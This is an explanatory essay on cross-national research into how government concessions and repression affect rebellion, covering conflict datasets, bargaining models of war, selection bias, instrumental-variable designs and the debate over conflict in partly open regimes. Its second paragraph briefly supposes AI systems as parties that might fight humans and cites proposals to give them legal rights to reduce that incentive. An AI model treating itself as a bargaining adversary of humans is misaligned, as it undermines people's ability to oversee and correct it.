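# Accommodation, Repression and Rebellion: The Cross-National Evidence

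## What accommodation, repression and rebellion mean, and how they are measured

Governments often face groups that could rebel, such as an ethnic minority with no share in government or a region that wants to secede. A government can concede some of what the group wants, use force against it, or do both. Political scientists compare many countries over many years to find out which response makes rebellion less likely.

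The question now comes up about AI systems too. Some legal scholars and philosophers propose to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, because they think a system with something to lose from conflict has less reason to fight humans. They draw on the same theory of war that political scientists apply to rebels, so evidence from human conflicts is relevant, though it may apply only in part.

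### Three terms and what resembles them

A challenger is an organised group that makes demands on the state and could resort to violence. *Accommodation* is a change in policy or institutions that meets some of a challenger's demands, and a single step of this kind is a concession. A president who announces a commission on minority languages has only made a promise, and the concession comes when schools are allowed to teach in those languages. Buying off a rebel commander is a bribe rather than a concession, because it doesn't change the rules for the commander's followers. A ministry for a minority politician is harder to classify, since it may be a bribe or a real share of power, depending on whether the minister decides anything.

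*Repression* is coercion by the state against challengers. The state can impose restrictions, as South Africa did when it banned the African National Congress in 1960, or use violence, as the Guatemalan army did when it killed students at the University of San Carlos in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers often treat restrictions and violence as interchangeable, though their effects may differ. Repression is selective if it targets people who took part in dissent, and indiscriminate if it targets their whole group or area.

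Repression differs from ordinary policing in its target and purpose. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* notes that every government has coercive capacity by definition, so the presence of armed police is not a sign of repression. Jailing a bank robber who happens to belong to a separatist party is policing, but jailing the party's treasurer on a tax charge that nobody else faces is repression, even if the charge is true.

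*Rebellion* is organised armed action against a government by people under its rule. Most collective defiance falls well short of that. The *Raleigh Report* (2026) from ACLED, a project that logs political events worldwide, covers more than a million demonstrations over about six years; 88.7 per cent were protests and 11.3 per cent riots. Riots can kill many people without amounting to rebellion, because the crowd has no standing organisation. In *Violent Political Protest*, Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022) built a separate dataset of cases in which informally organised civilians challenge a state and at least 25 people die in a year. According to Uppsala University's *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (2022), such protest often occurs alongside armed conflict but is not a stage on the way to it.

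Coups are harder to distinguish from rebellions, because a coup that meets resistance can become a civil war. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, listed 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, including 19 fights for control of the state led by people who had recently served in its government or army. Together with three popular revolutions, these 19 wars had a median length of 2.1 years, against an estimated 9.0 for the rest. Governments also have little opportunity to accommodate coup plotters, because a plotter who offers to bargain reveals the plot and loses nearly all chance of success. A study that pools coups with rural insurgencies therefore mixes cases in which nobody had yet made a demand with cases in which the government could have conceded something.

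A case is hard to classify when a government passes an autonomy law for a restive province and then arrests the people who use it, such as the councillors who convene the new assembly. The law resembles accommodation because it changes an institution, but a concession has to meet some demand, and an assembly whose members are in prison meets none. On this reading, the law was only a promise and the arrests are repression. They are closer to selective than indiscriminate repression, since the police picked out individuals for what they did, even though it was legal. If the same law also opened schools in the local language and those schools stay open, the province has received a concession and repression at once. Timing also complicates the classification, because the government may have meant the law when it passed it and gone back on it two years later, when it felt stronger.

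### Counting rebellions

Most of the statistical work relies on the Armed Conflict Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) requires an armed conflict to have a government on at least one side, a stated dispute over who governs or over the status of a territory, and at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year counts as a war. The opposition must have a name and a planned political campaign, which excludes spontaneous violence.

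Pettersson acknowledges the oddities that any such threshold produces. If two rebel groups with the same aim each fight the government and each clash kills 20 people, the dataset records no conflict, because neither pair reaches 25. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, but the same number between November and February may not. A single bombing, such as the one at Omagh in Northern Ireland in 1998, can be enough to meet the threshold.

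The higher threshold creates a different problem. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, point to Colombia, where the dataset records some level of conflict in every year from 1964 to 2013 but war in only ten of them. The death count does not settle whether that was one war with lulls or several wars, so anyone who wants to know whether a concession "ended" a Colombian war has to decide. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl made their own list of civil wars, defining them as breaks in the state's sovereignty over the whole country, and re-ran several published studies on it. The original results often weakened or reversed. Fearon used a third rule, which required at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, an average of 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side, so that one-sided massacres would not count as wars.

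Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars. Eight of the 65 were between states, and WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reported that all the others set a government against rebels inside its country, which leaves 57 rebellions in the sense used here. Because one state can face several territorial conflicts at once, the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, according to Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026). Global battle deaths are a poor measure of how much rebellion there is, because about 62 per cent of them came from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

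### Measuring power, concessions and coercion

Ethnic Power Relations is the standard source on access to power. For each year since 1946, its coders classify every politically relevant ethnic group by its hold on the national executive. A group may rule alone, be a senior or junior partner in a coalition, be powerless, or face active discrimination by the state. The literature describes groups in the last two categories as politically excluded. An older dataset, Minorities at Risk, drew criticism for how it selected groups and for subjective coding, as *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) recounts. Ethnic Power Relations also has gaps. It does not cover challengers who organise by class or ideology, and it records a group's position but not its resentment, which researchers infer from that position. Exclusion may also result from armed conflict, as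 it did in six of the 15 civil wars that the 2025 article traces in detail.

Two projects rate whole regimes. Polity gives each country a yearly score from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, and researchers usually call countries between −5 and +5 anocracies. The score is easy to use, but very different regimes can share it. One of its components also partly reflects factional conflict, which is a problem for studies that use the score to explain civil war. V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, asks several experts on each country to rate hundreds of separate features of its politics and combines their answers into indices with margins of error. Researchers can therefore distinguish freer elections from freer courts, for example. The ratings are still expert judgements, and an expert who knows that a country later collapsed may rate its earlier years more harshly. Neither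 project's headline score shows how a regime treats a particular group.

PA-X, a database at the University of Edinburgh, collects the texts of peace agreements since 1990 and codes their provisions on matters such as power-sharing, amnesty and territorial self-rule. It does not include concessions that a government makes without an agreement, and its coding does not show whether a provision was carried out.

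The main repression scales rest largely on the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Coders for the Political Terror Scale turn these reports into a grade from 1 to 5. The CIRI physical integrity index, which covers 1981 to 2011, adds up scores for killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. Both describe a country as a whole, so they cannot separate selective from indiscriminate repression, and a regime that people fear too much to challenge may score fairly well. Closer monitoring can also worsen a country's score even if repression has not changed. Yearly grades are less suitable if repression comes in long stretches, so *The Death and Life of State Repression* divides the years from 1976 to 2006 into spells, arguing that repression rarely changes unless something disturbs the ruling group. UCDP's figures on violence against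 civilians leave out extrajudicial killings in government facilities, where a good deal of repression takes place, which limits their use as a supplement.

Besley and Persson (2010), in *The Logic of Political Violence*, used a cruder indicator, purges, meaning the jailing or killing of opponents. They found purges without civil war in about 7 per cent of country-years since 1950. Their scheme places repression and civil war on a single scale. There is peace if neither side invests in violence, repression if only the government does, and civil war if both do. This scale does not separately identify repression during a civil war, which is much of what one would like to study.

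If the autonomy law came out of a signed agreement, PA-X contains its self-rule clause, and a study based on PA-X would count an accommodation. The Ethnic Power Relations coders look for actual influence, so they should leave the province's status unchanged. The arrests might move the national repression grade by a point, or not at all in a large country. Two careful researchers could therefore code the same episode differently, one as accommodation and the other as repression. Better coding would reduce that disagreement but not selection bias, the error that arises because governments choose which groups to accommodate or repress partly by how likely those groups are to rebel.

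### Why the parties fight at all

Suppose a state yields 100 in revenue, a war over it would destroy 20, and the rebels would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to the rebels and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the government. Any peaceful division that gives the rebels more than 48 and less than 68 leaves both sides better off than war. The width of that range, 20, equals the amount the war would destroy.

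The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why two sides fight when there are deals that both prefer to fighting. Such deals exist under very broad conditions, so an explanation of war must show why the sides failed to reach one, not just that one side expected to gain from fighting. Fearon wrote about states, but the argument requires only two armed parties and no authority above them that can enforce a bargain. He found two explanations convincing. He considered a third, that some stakes cannot be divided, weaker because the parties can usually add side-payments or link one issue to another.

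One answer is private information. Rebels know more than the government does about their own weapons and willingness to suffer, and they have a motive to exaggerate both, so the government discounts what they tell it. If it guesses too low and offers 40, it gets a war. Sometimes the stronger party can't prove its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how the two armies compared, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. Reputation matters as well. Fearon suggests that a small group such as the Chechens may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate, and that a leader may refuse a minor concession for fear of what other opponents would conclude from it.

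Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts all this but doubts that it explains long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side has a fairly accurate idea of what the other can do, but Fearon estimates that the median civil war lasts about seven years. The standard models also imply that a government with full information would always rather make concessions to a dissatisfied opponent than fight, however large those concessions had to be. Powell thinks this is wrong about cases like Britain in 1939, where leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about Hitler's aims.

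The other answer is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. In a five-period version of the example, each period yields 100 and war destroys 20 in every one. Rebels who fight now win everything with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a period to them, or 240 in total. If peace requires them to disarm, and their chance of winning then falls to 0.2, a war from the second period on would bring them only 0.2 × 80 = 16 a period, so the government would not have to offer them more than that.

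| Course of events | Rebels' total | Government's total |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 240 | 160 |
| Rebels disarm, receive all 100 at once, then 16 a period | 164 | 336 |
| Equal shares in all five periods | 250 | 250 |

The middle row shows the most generous offer that the rebels can believe. The government can hand over at most the whole of the first period's revenue, which gives the rebels 100 + 4 × 16 = 164. This is far below 240, so they fight. Equal shares would have left the rebels 10 better off than fighting and the government 90 better off. Both sides know this, but the rebels also expect the government to pay them 16 instead of 50 in the second period, because it would gain 34 by doing so.

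Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must break down when the amount one side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the government could secure 160 by fighting now and 4 × 64 = 256 by fighting after the rebels disarm. This rise of 96 is just below the 100 that peace saves, so the example narrowly misses the condition. The war in it also depends on the government's power to dictate terms once the rebels have disarmed, which Fearon's model likewise gives to the side that is growing stronger. If the disarmed rebels could set the terms instead, they could hold out for 36 a period, or 244 in all, which would be barely enough to preserve peace. But if their chance of winning after disarming fell to 0.1, they could hold out for at most 28 a period, or 212 in all, and they would fight no matter which side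 set the terms.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that rebels cannot keep their weapons after a settlement, as states do when they make peace with each other, because two armies cannot go on existing inside one reunited country. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, against 20 per cent of civil wars. Formal negotiations took place in 17 of the 41 civil wars in her data, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire, so unwillingness to talk was not the main obstacle.

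Power can also shift without disarmament. A government temporarily weakened by an economic crisis or a change of regime may offer a region autonomy. In Fearon's 2004 model, rebels who expect the government to revoke that autonomy once it recovers will refuse an offer they would accept if the government could bind itself to honour it. They fear an outcome like that of the province with the autonomy law and the jailed councillors.

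In Besley and Persson's model, the government cannot credibly promise future transfers, and the opposition cannot credibly promise to refrain from violence. A constitution that forces whoever holds office to share can take the place of these promises. When it gives the opposition close to half of all transfers, control of the state is no longer worth fighting for, and the model predicts peace. Besley and Persson tested this using events that governments do not choose, such as natural disasters, and found that these raised the risk of repression or civil war only in countries with weak constraints on those in power. This fits the theory and shows that constrained governments are safer, but it does not show how an unconstrained government could make a rebel group believe in new constraints.

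## Why governments that concede cannot simply be compared with those that repress

Because governments choose whom to concede to, selection bias can make a helpful concession look harmful. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak challengers make demands. A strong challenger rebels 50 per cent of the time if the government refuses and 40 per cent of the time if it concedes. For a weak challenger, the figures are 10 and 5 per cent, so concession helps with both kinds. If governments refused everyone, 60 of the 200 would rebel, or 30 per cent. If they conceded to everyone, 45 would, or 22.5 per cent, so the average benefit is 7.5 percentage points.

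A researcher who can't tell strong challengers from weak ones has only the totals, and these depend on who received the concessions.

| Who receives concessions | Rebellions after concession | Rebellions after refusal | Apparent effect of concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 strong, 20 weak | 32 + 1 = 33% | 10 + 8 = 18% | Raises the risk by 15 points |
| 20 strong, 80 weak | 8 + 4 = 12% | 40 + 2 = 42% | Lowers the risk by 30 points |
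| 50 strong, 50 weak | 20 + 2.5 = 22.5% | 25 + 5 = 30% | Lowers the risk by 7.5 points |

When governments concede mainly to strong challengers, concession looks harmful even though it helps with both strong and weak ones. When they concede mainly to weak challengers, its benefit looks four times as large as it is. A bigger dataset would not correct these errors. If there were 20,000 challengers and governments conceded to strong and weak ones at the same rates as before, the percentages would be identical, and the researcher would only be more confident in the wrong answer.

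### Which challengers receive concessions

Research has found both patterns, in different settings. After ethnic civil wars, governments seem to make concessions mainly to dangerous groups. In a draft paper, *Endogenizing Power-Sharing After Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Wucherpfennig (2011) argues that governments share power where they think peace depends on it, which is where renewed war is most likely. Wucherpfennig estimated the decision to share power and the return of war jointly, so that unmeasured causes of one could also affect the other. In these estimates, power-sharing secured peace at least as well as victory by either side, whereas earlier studies had found victory more effective. The correction depends on the statistical model, but the bias runs in the direction the bargaining argument predicts.

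The opposite pattern appears in sub-Saharan Africa, where Roessler found that rulers tend to exclude the groups that threaten them most, because they fear a coup from inside the government more than a rebellion from outside it. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* points out that this would lead researchers to overestimate how much exclusion causes war. The two findings are compatible, since rulers have reason to exclude a strong group if they fear a coup and to include it if they have failed to defeat it. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always runs in the same direction.

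Rebellion can also change policy, a problem known as reverse causation. A government may sign an agreement because the fighting has become unbearable, or dismiss a minority's ministers because members of that minority have taken up arms. In a dataset with one row per year, a rebellion in March and a dismissal in September appear in the same row, with no record of which came first. Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, note that governments adopt power-sharing agreements during periods of violence, so the raw correlation between agreements and violence is positive. Using last year's policy to predict this year's rebellion helps only a little, because governments also act on trouble they expect.

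### Threats that leave no trace

Dissidents also act on how they expect a government to respond. Suppose one government is known for shooting protesters and another for talking to them, and each rules over 100 groups with a grievance. Under the violent government, 90 groups stay at home out of fear, ten come forward and five of those rebel. Under the other, all 100 come forward and 20 rebel. A dataset of active challengers would omit the 90 groups that stayed at home, so it would show a rebellion rate of 50 per cent under the violent government and 20 per cent under the other, even though the violent government had only a quarter as many rebellions. Datasets that list all ethnic groups, such as Ethnic Power Relations, include quiet groups but do not show whether they are content or afraid.

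Pierskalla (2010), in *Protest, Deterrence, and Escalation*, used game theory to work out when an opposition group should be expected not to protest. In the model in the article's 2009 manuscript, the group first decides whether to protest. The government then concedes or represses, and the opposition either escalates to open conflict or gives up.

In an invented example of the game, holding office is worth 100 to either side. The opposition loses 30 by escalating, so after repression it escalates only if its chance of winning exceeds 30 per cent. The government loses 20 by conceding, 5 by repressing and 20 from open conflict. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open conflict, it can repress without provoking one, and it loses less by repressing than by conceding. The opposition foresees this and never protests. If the government's chance is only 60 per cent, repression would lead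 to a fight. Fighting would leave the government with an expected 60 − 20 − 5 = 35, against 80 if it concedes, so it concedes. Repression occurs in neither case, although the threat of it prevents protest in the first.

Repression does occur when the opposition is unsure how strong the government is. In this version, strong governments repress protest and weak ones concede. If a concession is worth *p* to the opposition, protesting does it harm *c* and repression does it a further *r*, it protests only when it thinks the chance that the government is strong is below (*p* − *c*)/(*p* + *r*). With *p* = 20, *c* = 5 and *r* = 30, the threshold is 30 per cent. If the opposition protests and the government turns out to be strong, the government represses it and it then backs down. A study that compared what followed repression with what followed concession would therefore be comparing strong governments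 with weak ones.

Pierskalla explains repression that leads to escalation by adding a third party to the model, such as an army that will attempt a coup if it thinks the government is weak. A weak government may then repress protesters to look strong, and an opposition that can mobilise easily may fight back. In another outcome of the model, both strong and weak governments concede and the army attempts a coup, which Pierskalla likens to events in Thailand in 2006. The model is hard to test because the outcome depends partly on beliefs that no dataset records. It also assumes that a government cannot easily reverse a concession, which leaves out the commitment problem.

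### Rain as a substitute for an experiment

Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, tried to account for anticipation statistically. They asked whether dissent causes repression, rather than whether repression reduces dissent. Since each affects the other, measuring either effect requires separating it from the reverse effect.

Ritter and Conrad argue that preventive repression, such as curfews, surveillance and bans on assembly, stops less determined groups from protesting. Groups that protest anyway have shown that coercion does not easily frighten them, so the government has no obvious reply, and some governments repress harder while others concede. Where the government has not repressed in advance, the protesters include less determined groups that it can expect to put down. Ritter and Conrad therefore expected dissent to lead to repression only in countries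 that do little preventive repression.

To test this, they used rain as an instrument, meaning something that affects repression only by changing the amount of dissent. A wet day keeps some would-be protesters at home whatever the government is planning. If repression falls when rain reduces dissent, that is evidence that dissent causes repression.

The African data cover 1,159 provinces in 54 countries daily from 1990 to 2012, with more than six million observations. Records of demonstrations, riots, strikes and other anti-government violence came from news agency reports, and coders noted whether the government repressed each event. A second dataset covers the 48 contiguous US states from 1974 to 1995. Much preventive repression is hidden, so Ritter and Conrad used democracy as a stand-in for it, reasoning that constrained governments face worse consequences for attacking people without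 provocation. In a corrigendum under the same title, Ritter and Monroe (2024) fixed two coding errors, which changed the results little. The table gives the corrected estimates.

| Sample | Method | Extra repressed events per extra dissent event | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, all countries | Ordinary regression | 0.233 | 0.003 |
| Africa, all countries | Rainfall instrument | −0.088 | 0.092 |
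| Africa, non-democracies | Rainfall instrument | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Africa, democracies | Rainfall instrument | 0.271 | 0.067 |
| United States | Ordinary regression | 0.251 | 0.010 |
| United States | Rainfall instrument | 0.297 | 0.070 |

In the ordinary regression, 100 more dissent events in Africa are associated with about 23 more repressed events. With the instrument, this relationship disappears in non-democracies and remains in democracies, as Ritter and Conrad expected. The margin of error for non-democracies runs from about −0.11 to 0.11, so a small effect is still possible. The result does not imply that autocrats tolerate protest, since much of their coercion may happen before anyone protests. Democracies also differ from other regimes in many ways besides preventive repression, so the contrast may have another cause.

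The main objections are that rain may affect policing and news coverage as well as protest. Ritter and Conrad argue that the leaders who order repression are not out in the rain and that police follow orders in any weather. They note that in Bangkok in 2012, police turned out in large numbers for a rally that a downpour had thinned. But according to the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog, a heavy rainy season in Zambia cuts off whole districts for months, and a flooded road stops police as well as protesters. Rain may also keep reporters away, which matters when the data come from news agencies.

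Mellon (2025) examined this objection systematically in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, a review of 289 studies that found 194 variables researchers had linked to weather. Each is a possible route by which rain could affect an outcome without passing through the cause under study, and many could be strong enough to overturn published results. Only the routes that lead to repression matter for Ritter and Conrad's results, but nobody can show that no such routes exist. Gaurav Sood, in a comment in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), adds that researchers can measure rain by its amount, its duration or the area it covers, and may settle on whichever measure predicts best.

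In the corrected estimates, more rain goes with less dissent in non-democracies but with more dissent in African democracies and the United States. The regressions also include each day's share of the year's rainfall, which has the opposite pattern of signs, so neither coefficient is easy to interpret alone. Still, if rain affected dissent only by keeping people at home, one would expect the same signs everywhere. Rainfall predicts dissent well by the usual statistical test, but *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows that, because neighbouring areas get similar rain, standard tests can indicate effects that do not exist in up to 99 per cent of cases.

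Even if rainfall is a valid instrument for dissent, researchers can use it only to estimate how governments respond to the kind of dissent that rain can prevent. Rain is unlikely to deter a group that is prepared to take up arms.

### What each research design needs

Researchers have several other ways to get round selection bias, and each replaces the simple comparison with a different one.

| Design | What it compares | What it has to assume |
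|---|---|---|
| Matching | Similar challengers with and without a concession | No unmeasured trait affects both the concession and the risk of rebellion |
| Instrument | Cases that an outside factor pushed towards concession and cases that it did not | The factor is unrelated to other causes of rebellion and works only through the concession |
| Difference-in-differences | The change after a concession and the change elsewhere over the same period | Without the concession, both places would have changed equally |
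| Discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cut-off in a rule | Nobody can choose their side of the cut-off, and nothing else changes there |
| Randomised trial | Places that won a programme by lottery and places that lost | The programme does not affect the places that lost |
| Case tracing | The order of events and the evidence of motives within each case | The surviving records are good enough to rule out other explanations |

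Matching challengers by strength would solve the problem in the example of the 200 challengers if researchers could measure strength perfectly. Suppose instead that their measure misclassifies a quarter of the strong challengers and a quarter of the weak ones, and that governments concede to 80 strong challengers and 20 weak ones. Among challengers that researchers classify as strong, 37 per cent rebel after a concession and 27 per cent after a refusal. Among those classified as weak, the figures are 25 and 13 per cent. Concession still looks harmful in both categories.

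An instrument can deal with traits that nobody has measured, but small faults in it distort the estimate greatly. Suppose a historical accident makes concessions 20 percentage points more common and, through them alone, makes rebellion 1.5 points less common. Dividing 1.5 by 0.20 gives the true benefit of concessions, 7.5 points. If the accident also reduces rebellion by one point through some other route, the estimate rises to 12.5. If it makes concessions only five points more common, the same fault raises the estimate to 27.5.

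This seems to happen often. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, replicated 67 articles containing 70 instrumental variable designs. Researchers usually turn to instruments because they suspect that ordinary regression exaggerates, yet the instrument gave a larger estimate than ordinary regression in 68 of the designs, and one at least five times as large in 24. Lal and colleagues mainly blame weak or invalid instruments. They are also sceptical of many instruments justified by theory or background knowledge, a type that made up 60 per cent of the sample. Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016) used an instrument of this type in *Who Inherits the State?*, where they predicted which groups held power at independence from differences between colonial empires.

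Difference-in-differences removes the effect of any lasting difference between places, including differences that nobody has measured. If monthly deaths fall from 60 to 30 in a province that receives a concession and from 50 to 40 in one that does not, the estimated effect is a reduction of 20 deaths a month. This method can overstate the effect of a concession because governments often concede when violence is at its worst, and some of the fall that follows might have happened anyway. Fighters may also step up attacks just before a deal to improve their terms, which makes the later decline look steeper.

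Regression discontinuity designs can be convincing where a fixed rule decides which places get a policy. A Swedish reform, for example, made a municipality's form of government depend on a population threshold, and places just above and just below such a threshold should be much alike. But the results apply only near the threshold, and many studies have too few cases there to detect an effect. Governments also rarely grant autonomy by formula.

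A lottery balances strong and weak challengers without anyone having to identify them, as the bottom row of the first table does by construction. Case tracing can establish whether conflict or exclusion came first, as it did in the six civil wars where conflict preceded exclusion, but it cannot estimate an average effect. All 15 cases in that study ended in civil war, so they cannot show how often exclusion leads to no war.

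### Why local programmes are easier to test

National concessions are too rare to test in a randomised trial, even if governments agreed to assign them by lottery. A trial would need about 540 challengers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 7.5-point benefit in the example at the usual standard of statistical significance. The world had 57 rebellions in 2025, and Mueller and Rauh count only 73 comprehensive power-sharing agreements between 1989 and 2020. A jobs programme is easier to test by lottery because it can cover a thousand villages.

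Local programmes are also politically easier to assign by lottery. A government that cannot afford to build roads everywhere at once loses little by drawing lots for which villages go first, and the villages still waiting provide the comparison. No president would draw lots to decide which region gets its own parliament. A new constitution applies to the whole country on the same day, so the country can only be compared with other countries. Autonomy for one region may also lead its neighbours to raise their own demands or expect the same offer, so a group that the government refused is no longer a comparison unaffected by the concession.

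Village trials also have limits. Violence that falls in one village may have moved to the next, which would make a programme look better than it is. More importantly, a village can accept a road without giving up any weapons, whereas rebels who accept a national settlement usually have to disarm and trust the government to keep its word. A successful road trial is therefore weak evidence of whether rebels would believe a promise of autonomy.

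## Partly open regimes between democracy and autocracy

The best-known finding from comparisons of whole countries is that civil war is most likely in anocracies, which score near the middle of the Polity scale. The chance that a civil war begins in a given year rises from harsh autocracy to a peak near the middle of the scale, then falls towards full democracy, a pattern political scientists call an inverted U. But new conflicts begin in only about 4 per cent of country-years, so even in an anocracy a year usually passes without one.

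The usual explanation is that a closed autocracy gives people reasons to rebel but stops them from organising, while a full democracy lets them organise but also gives them a peaceful way to get what they want. Under a partly open regime, opponents can meet, publish and recruit, but they can't win office or change policy, and the police are too weak or too restrained to deter them. Suppose openness runs from 0 to 1, the share of groups able to organise equals openness, and the share with a reason to rebel equals one minus openness. If the two are independent, 9 per cent of groups have both the means and the reason at an openness of 0.1, 25 per cent at 0.5, and 9 per cent again at 0.9. Two steady trends can therefore produce a peak at middle levels of openness. The example assumes that repression weakens as a regime opens, so it would not fit a ruler who holds elections but keeps an efficient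 secret police.

In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001) tested whether middle regimes are the most prone to civil war, using data on 152 countries from 1816 to 1992. Middle regimes tend to be short-lived, so many have changed recently, and their wars might result from that change rather than from being half open. They therefore separated a regime's level of openness from recent change in it. Middle regimes remained the most prone to civil war even after they had time to settle, so recent change does not fully explain their wars. A country that had scored 0 for twenty years would still be at greater risk than an old autocracy. According to Brookings (2017), Fearon and Laitin reached a similar conclusion for 1945 to 1999 using a different list of civil wars.

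In *Political Opportunity Structures, Democracy, and Civil War* (2010), Gleditsch and Ruggeri used data for 1946 to 2004. The coefficients of their first regression imply that, for countries with the same income, population and history of conflict, the odds of a new conflict are more than two and a half times as high at a Polity score of 0 as at either end of the scale.

### Violence inside the democracy score

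The main objection concerns what a middling Polity score measures. Polity adds up points for several features of a regime, including competition between political groups. Open competition earns three points and factional competition earns one. Under the coding rules, factional competition is hostile and often violent, and in extreme cases it may include civil war.

A hypothetical country earns four points for how it chooses and limits its president. With open competition, it scores 7 and counts as a democracy. If two ethnic parties then arm their followers and coders reclassify the competition as factional, the score falls to 5 and the country counts as an anocracy, even though its laws and elections have not changed. A researcher would see a middling regime with a civil war, but the violence caused the middling score.

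In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) removed from the scale the components that have a factional category, and the relationship between middle regimes and civil war disappeared. He concluded that the original finding had mostly shown the already accepted link between political violence and civil war.

Collapsed states cause a similar problem. Newer versions of Polity give a score of 0 to a country whose central authority has broken down completely. Somalia's did in 1991, so this rule puts Somalia at the midpoint between autocracy and democracy, though it had not introduced half-democratic institutions. In Gleditsch and Ruggeri's first regression, the odds of a new conflict were about 18 times as high in a collapsed state as in an otherwise similar regime with a genuine score of −10. The rule therefore adds some cases with a very high risk of conflict to the middle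 of the scale.

Polity's makers draw a different lesson from the factional code. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole 2023) describes more than twenty years of work for the US government's Political Instability Task Force. Factionalism stands out in the latest models from that work. But the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, counts a country as factional if it has either the factional code or the code for collapsed authority. This combined measure may be useful to a forecaster, who needs a warning sign and doesn't much care what caused it, but it can't show that half-open institutions lead to war.

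Gleditsch and Ruggeri tried to keep the whole scale and mark the suspect codes separately. They also took account of irregular changes of leader, such as coups, as a sign of state weakness. In their preferred regression, each extra point of democracy lowers the odds of conflict by about 5 per cent, with no peak in the middle. That would rule out the inverted U, but one of their markers looks mistaken. They treated code 1 on political competition as factional, whereas the Center for Systemic Peace uses code 3 for factional competition and code 1 for regimes that repress competition altogether. Every country that scores −10 has code 1, so the marker separates the harshest autocracies from other regimes, and its coefficient is negative. When this coefficient is included, the odds of conflict are about 16 per cent lower for a country at −10 than for an unmarked country at 0, and about 38 per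 cent lower for a country at +10. The regression therefore still shows a slight hump in the middle of the scale.

Vreeland's remedy also has a drawback, because the components he removed record how freely people can take part in politics, and the proposed mechanism concerns that freedom. The remaining components cover how a country chooses its leaders and limits their power, which is a poor test of whether letting people organise is dangerous.

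### Elections, freedoms and constraints

V-Dem rates parts of democracy separately, which allows a better test. In *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues (2016) found an inverted U between V-Dem's overall index of electoral democracy and the risk of conflict from 1946 to 2010. When they repeated the analysis for parts of the index, the risk was highest at intermediate levels of freedom of association and expression, but it fell almost steadily as elections became cleaner.

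Vreeland's objection applies to parts of the clean-elections index but not to the two freedom indices, which contain no rating of violence. Krishnarajan and colleagues examined seven election ratings separately, and only electoral violence and government intimidation produced a hump. Conflict was markedly more likely where governments intimidated opponents unsystematically than where they did so systematically. This fits the idea that weak repression fails to deter, and the claim in Zhukov's *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* (2022) that moderate repression increases opposition activity. However, a rating of intimidation partly measures the conflict it is supposed to explain. The analysis also controlled for little beyond income, population, past conflict and the rest of the index, so recent coups could account for some of the hump.

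The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy also avoids Polity's problems. It ranks regimes by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there are elections and whether the opposition can win them. Each level requires a country to meet the conditions below it. Using this index, *Electoral Democracy and Civil War* (2016) reports the highest risk in full autocracies and the lowest in full electoral democracies, with no peak between them. In *Revisiting Democratic Civil Peace*, Bartusevičius and Skaaning (2018) compared five types of regime from 1817 to 2006. Democracies with unconstrained competition were the safest, and those with only minimal competition were nearly as safe. Autocracies that held uncompetitive elections, with one party or several, were more peaceful than autocracies that held none.

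The Lexical Index results agree with the V-Dem results on elections. Holding partial elections seems no more dangerous than holding none. The higher risk at middle levels of openness appears when researchers measure freedom to speak and organise. Researchers therefore disagree about anocracies partly because their scales measure different kinds of openness.

Most studies of whether violence peaks in partly open regimes choose the shape of the curve in advance, typically by adding the square of the democracy score to a regression. This forces the line into a symmetrical hump or trough, even if the danger is concentrated in one narrow band of scores. In *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, Jones and Lupu (2018) counted over 100 studies of the question, with inconclusive results, and tried a method that assumes no curve. They averaged the predictions of many decision trees, each of which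 repeatedly splits the data at whatever value of whatever variable best separates violent cases from peaceful ones. The predicted risk can therefore rise or fall anywhere along the democracy scale. They found the most consistent support for "more violence in the middle" in minor civil conflict, and no support for the idea that repression peaks there.

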